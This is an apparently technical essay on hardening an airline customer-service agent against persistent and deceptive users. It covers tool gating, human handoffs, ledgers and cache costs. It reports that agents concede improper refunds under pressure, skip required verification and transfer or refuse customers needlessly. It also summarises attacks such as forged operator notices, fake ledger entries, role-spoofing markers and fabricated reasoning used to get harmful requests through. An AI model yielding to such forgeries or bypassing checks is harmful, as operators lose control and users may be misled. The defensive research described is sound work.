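The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 1. Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added instructions to restate the change and ask again when a customer pushed back. In that test, the Concordat agent passed slightly more tasks than the standard one, but both the model and the instructions had changed.

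The gate changed the cost by less than a cent per conversation. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent cost $1.64 and the standard agent $1.76. With cooperative customers, the figures were $1.49 and $1.70. The Concordat agent was cheaper in these runs probably because it sent fewer tool descriptions. With gpt-4.1 it cost more ($3.47 against $3.13) because its conversations were longer. Each total covers about 50 conversations.

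Changing the tools during a conversation can confuse a model. In an early trial, one model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then explained in the system prompt that the available tools can change.

### A gate for the refund

The two-state version wouldn't stop the airline customer, because a reply such as "Yes, I know it's non-refundable, but I've lost my job" contains the word "yes" and would unlock the cancellation tool. The airline needs to check eligibility as well as consent. Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent has separate states for a verified identity and a refund awaiting human approval, and the airline could extend the idea as follows.

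| State | Tools the model receives | What leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | Identity check | The check succeeds |
| Identified | Booking lookup, refund check | The refund check returns true for a reservation |
| Eligible | Booking lookup | The customer presses a button to confirm |
| Confirmed | Booking lookup, cancellation | The cancellation goes through |

At turn 15 the customer is still in the "identified" state, because the refund check has returned false each time. Even if the story about the phone call would lead the model to cancel, it has no cancellation tool to use. The harness has to tie the "eligible" and "confirmed" states to one reservation, or a customer could qualify with one ticket and cancel another. The harness should apply the same restrictions to vouchers and credits.

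Concordat checks such a design before any customer uses it. It rejects a design containing a state from which the conversation could never reach a permitted outcome. It also rejects an extension that skips the original steps, so a developer who later adds an instant-refund tool gets an error.

### Rules that code can and cannot follow

A rule can be programmed as a path if code can read everything the rule depends on. Code can read a user's confirmation, preferably from a button, because a search for "yes" would also accept "yes, but not that one". It can also read the result of an identity check and recorded facts such as fare class. Rules about illness can be only partly programmed. A flow can require a medical certificate before it continues, but someone still has to judge whether the insurance covers the condition.

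The database has no field for hardship, but a developer could still write "the customer is in serious financial difficulty" as a condition in the flow, because Colang lets a model evaluate descriptions in plain language. The flow would look as strict as the others, but its outcome would depend on how a model interprets the customer's story, and the customer has been trying to influence that interpretation since turn 9. The airline in the example avoids this problem because its policy gives hardship no weight, so the flow needs no branch for it.

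An airline that wants to offer goodwill vouchers can't specify in advance which customers deserve one, but it can program limits, such as one voucher per customer per year, worth at most $50. The agent then decides only whether to offer the voucher, and a customer who talks it into an undeserved one gains at most $50 a year.

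## Handing the customer to a person after repeated requests

Capping vouchers limits what a persistent customer can gain, but the customer can keep asking. Most scaffolds keep the agent in the conversation and try to make each refusal more reliable. Handing the customer to a person takes the agent out of the conversation, so the customer can no longer press it to break its rules.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly granting the refund each time the customer asks, independent of the other requests. Over the five requests, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the harness hands the customer to a person at the third request, the agent answers only two, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or 10%. To do as well over all five requests, a reminder would have to cut the chance per request from 5% to 2%. Real requests aren't independent, though. In the IBM experiment,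 a false premise that failed at first often worked later, which makes later requests riskier and an early handoff more valuable.

### Choosing a trigger

The harness needs a rule for when to transfer. The table compares five triggers, using the airline customer as the example.

| Trigger | How the harness detects it | When it would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repeats | The count in the refusal ledger | Turn 9, if the limit is two repeats | Customers can learn how often to ask |
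| Disputed fact | The customer cites something no record can settle | Turn 15, the promise by phone | Anyone can invent such a claim |
| Distress | A model rates the customer's messages | Turn 9, the lost job | It often shows only late in a conversation |
| Request for a person | The customer's words, or a button | Never in this example | Some customers ask before the agent has tried to help |
| Low confidence | The model estimates its chance of being right | Unpredictable | Models estimate this badly |

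OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends transferring the customer to a person when the agent exceeds a limit on failed attempts, such as attempts to understand what the customer wants. It also recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as cancelling orders or authorising large refunds, until the operator has more confidence in the agent. A customer who keeps asking for a refund after a correct refusal fits neither case well, because the agent has understood the request and should not issue the refund. Educative's *Introduction to Claude certification*, a preparation course for an exam on Anthropic's models, recommends escalating when the policy has a gap or the customer asks for a person, and calls escalation based on negative sentiment a mistake.

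A transfer is easiest to justify when the customer asks for a person, and a button for making that request removes any doubt about what they meant. If the customer disputes a fact, the harness should transfer them only when it has no record that settles the dispute, as with the promise made by phone.

A limit on repeated requests works best as a backstop, because an agent may concede something well before the customer reaches it. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested seven models with simulated customers who revealed their circumstances gradually. They built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints on X in five industries, including airlines. Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when it had learned roughly 19% of what the customer could have told it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, made its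 first offer within two replies in 79%. Highly aggressive customers could also push agents into accommodating them too much.

These agents had no full company policy to break, so an early offer was poor handling but not necessarily a violation. Written procedures raised GPT-5's average score for handling complaints from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, as judged by GPT-5 itself, but hardly changed the average compensation it offered. An airline that relies on a handoff at the third request therefore needs limits on what the agent can offer before then. Ng and colleagues did not compare the models with human employees, but they advise against fully automating complaint handling without human oversight.

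### Late transfers of frustrated customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In the experiment, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 others worked without it. Software transferred a chat to a worker when the customer's problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer's messages showed frustration. Workers could also step in when they thought it necessary.

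The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences. The paper reports its logarithmic estimates of length as percentages without converting them, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the lengths here are converted.

| Type of chat | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers returning within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
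|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Transfers prompted by customer frustration tended to come late in the chat. After these transfers, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical transfers, and took less initiative in proposing solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation by that point, and that people should step in earlier.

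That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the tone of the customer's first message. The chats in the "frustrated" row had all gone badly later, while the matched human chats could have gone well or badly. Ratings also fell almost as much when there was no handoff, so customers may have been marking down the AI agent more than the late transfer. Few of these customers were disputing a refusal, since most of the chats in that row were about payments.

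It seems safest for the airline not to use distress alone as a reason to hand a customer to a person. Distress could instead lower the limit on repeated requests, so that an upset customer reaches a person after one repeat and a calm customer after two. A customer who seems to be at risk of self-harm should reach a person immediately, whatever the ledger contains.

### When the agent is unsure

A transfer based on low confidence depends on two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right, w the cost of a wrong decision and s the cost of an employee's time. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × w on average, and handing over costs s. The agent should therefore hand over when (1 − p) × w is greater than s, which means when

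p < 1 − s/w

If an employee's time costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $200, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 98% sure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive this threshold and show how far models are from it. They gave eight models recorded human decisions to predict, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and let each model act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while four other models did so at 91% or above. The accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases could not be predicted from its size or family. The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious an error would be and letting it reason more raised its share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to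 87%.

An operator that uses this trigger would first have to measure its own model on customer-service cases, which the study did not include. Relying on confidence can also fail when a customer is persuasive, because an agent that has accepted the story about the phone call may be quite sure that a refund is right and so have no reason to ask for help.

### What the employee should receive

An employee who sees only "customer wants refund" has to ask the customer to explain the problem again. Inkeep, which makes AI support agents, suggests that the agent's support ticket include what the customer asked, what the agent tried, what is still blocking a solution and quotations from the customer. Claude Prep Lab's *CCA-F Study Guide*, unofficial notes for the exam on Anthropic's models, adds the refund amount and a recommended action for employees who can't read the conversation.

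If the airline's harness waited until turn 15, its note could read:

- **Request:** refund of any amount on reservation K7Q2MD, first refused at turn 3 and repeated four times
- **Rule:** the cancellation rule, quoted in full from the current policy
- **Checked facts:** basic economy, booked nine days ago, no insurance, flight operating
- **Customer's claims:** has lost a job; booked by mistake; an employee promised an exception by phone
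- **Already offered or promised:** nothing
- **To settle:** did an employee promise an exception, and did that employee have the authority to do so?

Code can fill in nearly all of this note from the ledger and the booking record. The harness shouldn't ask the agent's model to write the note freely, because a model the customer has partly persuaded might list the phone promise as a fact. The same persuasion could affect a recommended action, so the airline may prefer to leave it out. The "already offered" line requires searching the agent's replies, but without it the employee will learn of a careless promise from the customer.

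### Staffing

The employee's time is the main cost. For an airline with 10,000 conversations a day that transfers 4% of them for eight minutes each,

staff hours = 10,000 × 0.04 × 8 / 60 = 53

That is nearly seven eight-hour shifts without breaks. Eight minutes is a reasonable guess, since the average chat in the Alibaba experiment lasted 7.7 minutes. But workers there handled about three chats at once and actively worked on each for only 4.1 minutes. At that rate, the airline would need 28 hours.

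The share of transfers is much less certain. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, suggests that an agent should typically handle 70–80% of enquiries without a person. Transferring the other 20–30% would take 267 to 400 hours a day. In the Alibaba experiment, people took over from the agent in 65% of chats. At that rate, transfers would take 867 hours a day. A figure of 4% is therefore more realistic for disputed refusals alone than for all transfers, and the airline would have to add these transfers to those it already makes for other reasons.

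### Objections

Handing over a persistent customer may simply give them a more lenient listener. In the opening example, an employee takes over for the last three requests, where the agent would have had a 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, chance of giving in. The handoff therefore reduces improper refunds only if employees wrongly grant refunds in fewer than 14% of the cases they receive. Exceptions that employees have the authority to make don't count as improper, since the airline chose to allow them.

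Better information should help employees hold to the rule. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* warns that human reviewers decide badly without context. It recommends showing them the agent's uncertainty, any signs of manipulation and similar past decisions. The airline can also compare refund rates for customers who asked the agent repeatedly and customers who went straight to an employee. If those who asked repeatedly get more refunds with equally weak cases, repeating a request improves a customer's chances.

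Honest customers may also have to wait, including those whose booking record is wrong. The harness can shorten some waits by checking the record again before transferring anyone. It also needs a plan for when no employee is free, such as after a storm that grounds many flights. AWS lists approval processes without a time limit or a fallback as a common mistake, because they can stall the agent indefinitely. The airline could open a written case with a date for the answer and let the agent keep helping with baggage or seats in the meantime. If the deadline passes, the refusal should stand until a person has looked at the case.

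Finally, an agent may transfer customers it could have served, as happened in the test of Concordat, the harness that withholds tools until the customer says "yes". Of the 13 Claude Haiku 5.5 runs that only the standard agent passed, 11 ended with the restricted agent transferring the customer after repeated refusals to confirm. The restricted agent only had to ask once more. The standard agent had made the change in those runs without the required consent.

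Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added instructions, including one not to transfer customers because of pushback. In that test, the restricted agent transferred 7 of 50 customers and the standard agent 11. The cause is unproven because the model also changed, and a gap of four conversations could be chance. The instruction also suits only customers who can get what they want by answering a question. Asking the airline customer to confirm again would not produce a valid refund, so the agent needs separate instructions for unconfirmed changes and for refused requests.

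The airline can limit needless transfers by having the harness decide from the ledger when to transfer, instead of letting the model transfer customers as it likes. It should also count the needless transfers. Anthropic suggests aiming for an escalation accuracy of at least 95%, but its definition compares only correct transfers with missed ones, so an agent that transferred everyone would score 100%. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into small programs, includes a stricter measure, a program that marks a conversation as correct if the agent escalated when it should have, or didn't when it shouldn't have. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as escalating, but giving the customer a phone number doesn't.

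### Ending the conversation without a person

An operator with no employees available could let the agent end the conversation instead. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in its consumer chat products, mainly as part of its research on whether AI systems have welfare that matters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the models may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive user have failed, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic also directs them not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. The ability seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's failed attempt to provoke the model into ending a conversation.

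Asking five times for a refund is not abuse, and ending the chat would do little to stop it. The user can open a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The airline customer could then try again with an agent that has no memory of the last attempt, unless the ledger is stored with the reservation. A customer with a valid complaint would have nowhere to take it. *Beyond the Single Turn* treats a refusal in a mental-health conversation as an experience that continues through any referral and its aftermath, and cites earlier work in which people felt abandoned. An airline customer usually has less at stake, but may also need somewhere to go next.

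The airline could stop reconsidering the refund but keep the chat open. After the third request, the harness would answer further refund requests with a fixed message that states the decision, the rule and how to appeal in writing. The agent would still answer everything else, and the harness would let the refund be reconsidered if the flight or the booking record changed.

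## Users who forge reminders or record entries

After four refusals, the airline customer could try imitating the harness at turn 15 by pasting in a fake notice that the refund policy has changed, or a fake ledger entry recording that a manager approved an exception. Reminders, ledger entries and pinned rules all reach the model as text, which the customer can imitate. These scaffolds are therefore only as reliable as the model's ability to tell the harness's text from a forgery.

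### How a model tells who is speaking

The harness sends each message with a role, but the model reads the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages with reserved tokens that mark where each one begins and ends, and a word just after the opening marker names the role. If a customer types characters that look like a marker, the software converts them into ordinary tokens, so the customer can't produce a real one. A model could identify any speaker by finding the last real opening marker and reading the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two layers can follow this rule.

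Large models don't follow it reliably, probably because they rarely need to during training. In ordinary conversations, the markers, layout and writing style all indicate the same role. For example, users write short requests and tools return structured data. A model can infer the role from any of these cues and almost always be right, unless someone deliberately makes them conflict.

Edelman and colleagues tested two of these cues separately by asking models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Some snippets had the style of a different role, while others were random web text surrounded by imitation markers. Style rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style. The results also depended on the wording of the question.

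Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a similar weakness inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on identical texts placed in different roles, so that it could learn only the effect of the role markers. They then gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening in which every message was marked as the user's. The probe assigned text in the style of the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being "reasoning" and 2% of being "user". The probability of "reasoning" was also 85% when the markers were correct.

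The probe's readings also predicted whether attacks on agents would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

### Tool results that imitate the user

The most extensive evidence on current models concerns text in tool results that imitates a user. If an airline booking has a free-text field, such as one for special requests, a customer could enter such text there, and the agent would read it as part of a tool result.

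Edelman and colleagues used office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read untrusted text. They measured how often an agent carried out an extra task when the real user asked for it, and how often it did so when the request came from text in a tool result imitating the user. The ratio of the two rates shows how much of the user's authority the imitation had. The table gives all figures in percent.

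| Model | Imitated user asks | Real user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

For four of the six models, the imitation worked about as well as a real request. The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error. In a second test with simpler tasks, imitation succeeded at least 98% of the time against five of six models and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

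The attackers in the main test could insert any text into the tool result, which a careful harness would not allow. More importantly, they were trying to gain a user's authority, while the airline customer already has that and needs the operator's authority.

### Users who imitate the operator

Fewer experiments have tested users who imitate the operator. One of the simpler attackers that Nakash and colleagues compared with CRAFT opened with a false system notice about the policy. It got GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 38 of 80 conversations (47.5%), compared with 34 (42.5%) for the plain simulated customer. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

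0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.475 × 0.525/80 + 0.425 × 0.575/80) = 0.05 ± 0.15

The notice could therefore have lowered the success rate by 10 points or raised it by 20. Against this older model, an attacker who just insisted did as well as one who used the notice, and CRAFT did far better by lying about the booking rather than about who was speaking.

Laddha and colleagues compared a real operator message with an imitation more directly. They put an instruction after a competing one, sometimes in the real developer role and sometimes in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator. The two gpt-oss models followed the instruction in about 88% of decided replies when it had the real role, and in 54% to 63% when it had only the label. In another test, the same models followed the later of two conflicting lines from a user, a tool or saved memory 51% to 58% of the time, so the false label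 may have added little to the effect of coming last. But the competing instruction never came from the operator, so the experiment can't show whether a false label would override a real policy.

A label may be more persuasive when it supports a factual claim. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a supposedly verified source backed a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. A ledger entry that records a manager's approval of an exception is also a factual claim, so it may be more convincing than a notice that changes the rules.

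A user can also imitate the model. Ye and colleagues sent six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests, each followed by fabricated reasoning in the model's own style. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fabricated reasoning, they succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time on the other three. When the researchers reworded the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. An airline should therefore test its agent against messages that imitate the agent's earlier conclusions.

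Chen found that a false operator announcement sometimes led agents to break pinned rules, which is the closest result to the airline's situation. None of these experiments tested a forged ledger entry.

### Reminders in the customer's own channel

Some builders deliver reminders in the user role because models follow them more often there. This is fairly safe in a coding agent such as OpenDev, whose user wants the agent to succeed. In an airline's agent, genuine reminders arrive in the same role as the customer's messages, so the model has to accept real operator instructions in that role and reject forged ones that look the same.

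The rules that AI suppliers publish give forged reminders and record entries little authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) combines several suppliers' documents into one ranking, which puts the developer's instructions above the user's and gives no authority to tool results or to text quoted inside a user message. An early version of OpenAI's rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, likewise tells models to treat instructions inside quoted text as information. By these rules, a record entry that a user pastes in as a quotation carries less weight than the user's own request.

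*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) covers text in a user's turn that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic. Claude should be wary of giving such text more than a user's level of trust, unless something verifies the claim or clearly shows that the user didn't write the text. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. For example, it can follow a supposed operator's request not to curse, because it would follow the same request from a user.

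An airline could use this distinction by letting messages in the user role tighten the rules but never loosen them. A genuine reminder that the ticket doesn't qualify could still work in that role, while a forged exception should have no effect. The system prompt would have to state this rule, because the reminder would otherwise carry no more authority than the customer's objection to it. The airline would also need to test the rule, since the constitution describes intended behaviour and says training doesn't always produce it.

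### A channel the customer cannot write to

The cleaner solution is to send reminders in a role that only the harness can use. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how the harness can add a system message after the customer's message. The model treats the system message as coming from the operator and gives it precedence if the two conflict. The harness can also make a system message transient by limiting it to a single turn.

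The operator's channel is protected only if the harness keeps the customer's words out of it. For most models, Anthropic suggests using a system message to quote what the user typed while the agent was working. The airline should not do this, because it would put a possible forgery in the operator's channel. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes the general problem that text gains authority when the harness copies it into a higher-ranked message.

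A ledger can cause the same problem if it quotes the customer. The airline's record from turn 15 should use a fixed phrase, such as "claims a promise by phone, unverified", instead of the customer's own sentence. Compaction needs similar care, because if the customer pastes a forged exception at turn 12 and the harness summarises the conversation at turn 14, the summary might present the exception as fact without recording that the customer claimed it.

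Models trained to resist forged messages may also ignore genuine ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can treat a system message placed right after a tool result as untrusted text, because they are trained to resist instructions hidden in tool results. A reminder placed right after a booking lookup would be in that position, unlike one placed after the customer's message. Anthropic also advises developers using these two models never to put harness notices and the user's words in the same block of text.

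The protected role also helps only if the model gives it priority. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, it made a large difference for gpt-oss, but the Qwen models often followed later instructions over a system message. An airline using a model like the Qwen ones may have to send its reminders in the user role and rely on code to stop improper refunds.

### Rebuilding the record before every reply

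The harness should store the ledger in its own database and give the model a fresh copy before each reply. A forged entry then stays in the customer's message and never enters the record. This protection fails if the agent can write entries, because a customer could persuade it to record an exception, which would then appear genuine in the next copy. Code should therefore fill in any field that could justify a refund.

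The fresh copy should also state what the record does not contain. If the ledger doesn't mention exceptions when a booking has none, nothing in it contradicts the customer's forged approval. A line such as "Approved exceptions for K7Q2MD: none (checked just now)" gives the model a fact to set against the claim. The status line in the study by Basta and colleagues worked similarly, and most of the models they tested followed it.

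Removing the old copies can cause errors. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some models' saved reasoning is tied to every earlier message, and a request can fail if the harness has changed one. A system message that lasts for one turn avoids this because the harness leaves the history unchanged.

### Filters, secret codes and detectors

A filter can remove or alter any characters in the customer's message that resemble role markers or the harness's own tags. It takes little effort to add and is worth having, but it doesn't stop every imitation. When Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo's default formatting, which escapes special characters in tool results, their attack failed against Claude Opus 5 but succeeded 86.6% as often as a real user's request against GPT-5.4. With another format and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the figure was about 83% for both models. A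 filter also has nothing to remove when a forgery relies on style alone.

Training a model to resist one cue also leaves it vulnerable to the other. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style and another to resist imitation markers. Each copy identified the role correctly in every test of the cue it was trained on. The copy trained on markers failed every test of style. The copy trained on style failed every test with imitations of Qwen's own markers and was right 36.2% of the time with other imitation markers.

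The harness could instead add a secret code to each genuine reminder and explain in the system prompt that messages without the code are not from the operator. Guessing the code is hopeless. If it has b random bits, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is at most

n / 2ᵇ

A million guesses at a 64-bit code have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including the right one. A leak is much more likely, because the code has to be in the model's context and the model might repeat it to the customer. The harness can reduce this risk by changing the code every turn and blocking any reply that contains it.

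Even a secret code that never leaks may not help much, because models already accept text that lacks the reserved tokens, which customers can't forge. A model could also accept a forgery that lacks the code if it sounds right. Laddha and colleagues also found that models don't reliably obey explicit priority labels. Even with only two priority levels, no model followed the higher-priority instruction in at least 95% of usable replies.

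A detector can check whether the model has mistaken one role for another. The simplest version asks the model who wrote a passage. In a test by Edelman and colleagues, this caught every successful imitation. But when the attacker added an instruction to lie about the source, it caught none with Gemma 4 31B and 25% with Qwen3.5-27B.

Their better detector is a probe that estimates, for each token in a tool result, whether the model is treating it as tool output. If hₜ is the model's internal activity at token t, the probe calculates

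sₜ = w · hₜ + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that a higher score means "less like a tool". The score for the whole message is the highest sₜ, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text. If that score passes a threshold, the harness knows that the model has probably confused the roles, because it knows the text really came from a tool.

The researchers trained the probe on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style to learn from. On both models, it detected more than 99% of the imitations that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. The probe checks tool results, so the airline would need a new one for customer messages that the model mistakes for the operator's. The airline would also need access to the model's internal activity, which an operator has with an open-weight model but usually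 not with one that a supplier hosts. Suppliers can run such probes, and Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic uses them to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

### Checking the claim instead of the speaker

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain such attacks but not eliminate them. The airline therefore needs a check that works even when the model acts on a forgery. It could keep a table of approved exceptions, each with a reservation number, the employee who approved it and an expiry date. Only employees could add entries. The cancellation tool would refuse to cancel any ineligible booking that had no entry, so the customer's forged approval would not release the money.

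The harness has to make this check itself, because an agent may skip it. Nakash and colleagues added a rule to the retail version of τ-bench that the agent must verify a customer's secret token before changing an order. The verification tool always reported that the token was invalid, so an agent that used it and respected the result would always refuse the change. CRAFT still got agents to make the change without verification in 2.5% of conversations with GPT-4o and 31.7% with Qwen2.5 70B.

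The table of exceptions can't stop a deceived agent from promising a refund, so the airline should also measure how often forgeries change what the agent says. Simulated customers could send a false notice of an exception in some conversations, while in others the harness sends the same notice through its protected channel. The ratio that Edelman and colleagues used then becomes

refunds promised after the forged notice / refunds promised after the genuine notice

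A ratio near 1 means the agent doesn't distinguish between the two. A ratio near 0 is better, as long as the agent also acts on the genuine notice. The airline should run a third set of conversations with no notice at all, because some customers will get a promise just by asking.

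## What the scaffolds cost in tokens, delay and wrong refusals

Nearly every scaffold gives the model more text to read, which the operator pays for. Some scaffolds also need extra model calls, which can keep the customer waiting. A scaffold may also make the agent so cautious that it refuses customers who are entitled to what they ask for.

### Tokens over thirty turns

Suppose the airline's policy is 2,500 tokens long and a conversation runs for 30 turns, with one model call per turn. A transient reminder with the full policy before every reply adds 30 × 2,500 = 75,000 input tokens. A full reminder every fifth turn adds 15,000. Fragments of 150 tokens before every reply add 4,500, plus the input to the model that extracts them.

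If the harness keeps every full reminder in the history, the model reads one copy at turn 1, two at turn 2 and thirty at turn 30:

2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,500 × 465 = 1,162,500

These totals depend on the number of model calls, not the number of turns. If the agent uses one tool in half of the turns, it makes 45 calls, and a transient full reminder before each call adds 112,500 tokens. Anthropic's transient system messages disappear when a tool result arrives, so the harness must resend the reminder if the agent should still see it.

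### Prompt caching

Most of the context at turn 15 is the same as it was at turn 14. With prompt caching, the provider saves its processing of the start of a context, reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text, and charges much less for the reused part. If something in that text changes, the provider can't reuse anything from that point onwards.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists input prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 of $2 per million tokens for ordinary text, $2.50 for text written to the cache and $0.10 for text read from it. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. The table applies these prices to the added tokens in the example.

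| Reminder | Added tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy every turn, transient | 75,000 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Full policy every fifth turn, transient | 15,000 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Fragments every turn, transient (extraction not included) | 4,500 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Full policy every turn, kept | 1,162,500 | $2.33 | $0.30 |

Caching doesn't make transient reminders cheaper, because the harness deletes each one before the model can reuse it. Kept reminders incur a charge for caching each copy once (75,000 tokens) and a lower charge each time the model rereads it (1,087,500 tokens). Caching therefore reduces the cost of keeping reminders from more than fifteen times the cost of deleting them to about twice that cost.

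The cost of fragments depends mostly on the model that extracts them. If Claude Haiku 5.5 reads the whole policy every turn and copies out 150 tokens, extraction costs about $0.01 per conversation, bringing the total cost of the fragments to $0.02. If Sonnet 5.5 does the extraction without caching, the total is about $0.20, more than the full reminder costs.

Transient full reminders would cost $1,500 a day for 10,000 daily conversations of this length. If the harness reminds the agent only after a refusal at turn 3, and 4% of conversations contain such a refusal, the daily cost falls to $54.

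### Changes that break the cache

A small edit near the start of the context can cost more than a long reminder at the end. Suppose the context starts with the 2,500-token policy and grows by 400 tokens a turn. Over 30 turns the model reads 261,000 tokens, which cost about $0.06 with caching. If the harness writes the current time at the top of the system prompt before every reply, nothing after it matches the cache, and the whole context has to be cached again each time. This raises the cost to $0.65, and the extra $0.59 is about four times the cost of the full reminders.

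In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt. For the baseline, they prevented caching by putting a new identifier at the start of the prompt. Baseline sessions cost about five times as much as sessions using each model's best caching method for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and less than twice as much for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They filled the caches beforehand and recorded that cost separately, so the comparison slightly favours caching.

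A reminder or ledger entry therefore belongs after the customer's latest message, where it leaves the earlier text unchanged. Several other scaffolds can break the cache:

- **Withholding tools:** tool descriptions come before everything else, so changing the list discards the whole cache. Sikaroudi's gate changed the cost by less than a cent per conversation, but a longer conversation has more to lose. Anthropic lets the harness list every tool at the start and withdraw one through a later system message.
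- **Compaction:** the harness has to cache the context again from the new summary onwards.
- **OpenAI's top-level instructions:** from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI places these after the conversation and charges the full input price for them every time. A policy there works like a transient full reminder and costs the same $0.15. In a developer message at the start, it can be cached.

The cache can also expire if the customer takes too long to reply. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, while OpenAI's lasts at least 30 minutes on recent models. Both suppliers report how many tokens each request read from the cache, and the airline should monitor that number. LiteLLM, whose software translates requests for model suppliers, has published an account of a caching failure that followed the introduction of mid-conversation system messages.

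### Delay

A scheduled reminder needs no extra model call, so it adds only the time the model takes to process it. Lumer and colleagues found that the best caching method shortened the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%, depending on the model. Reprocessing a prompt of at least 10,000 tokens therefore accounted for less than a third of the wait, and a 2,500-token reminder should add much less. With GPT-4o, caching only the system prompt cut the wait by 31%, but caching everything lengthened it by 9%, probably because the system saved tool results it would not reuse.

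Text the model writes is slower and more expensive than text it reads. If a form like Parlant's makes the model write 100 extra tokens before each reply, it adds 3,000 output tokens over the conversation. At Sonnet 5.5's output price of $10 per million, those tokens cost $0.03, the same as 15,000 tokens of reminders.

Extraction has to finish before the agent starts its reply, because the fragments must be in the context. The airline can avoid the wait by preparing fragments in advance for each kind of request or tool. A check on the finished reply also causes a delay, since the customer can't see any text until the check is complete. A guard model, which approves or blocks tool calls, adds a wait only when the agent proposes one. The harness can write ledger entries and summarise old messages while the customer reads the reply.

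The harness can check the customer's message against the ledger while the agent drafts its reply. Suppose the check takes half a second, roughly what small specialised checks added in NVIDIA's test, and one message in ten matches an entry. If the agent waits for the check, every reply is half a second slower. If it starts drafting at once, the harness can hold back the draft and any tool calls until the check finishes, and restart the agent with the ledger entry only if there is a match. Nine replies in ten then have no noticeable delay, and the average added delay falls to 0.05 seconds, but the airline pays for the discarded drafts.

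### Measuring wrong refusals

The wrong-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the agent refuses:

wrong-refusal rate = permitted requests refused / all permitted requests

A test that contains only forbidden requests has no permitted ones to count, so it can't reveal this rate.

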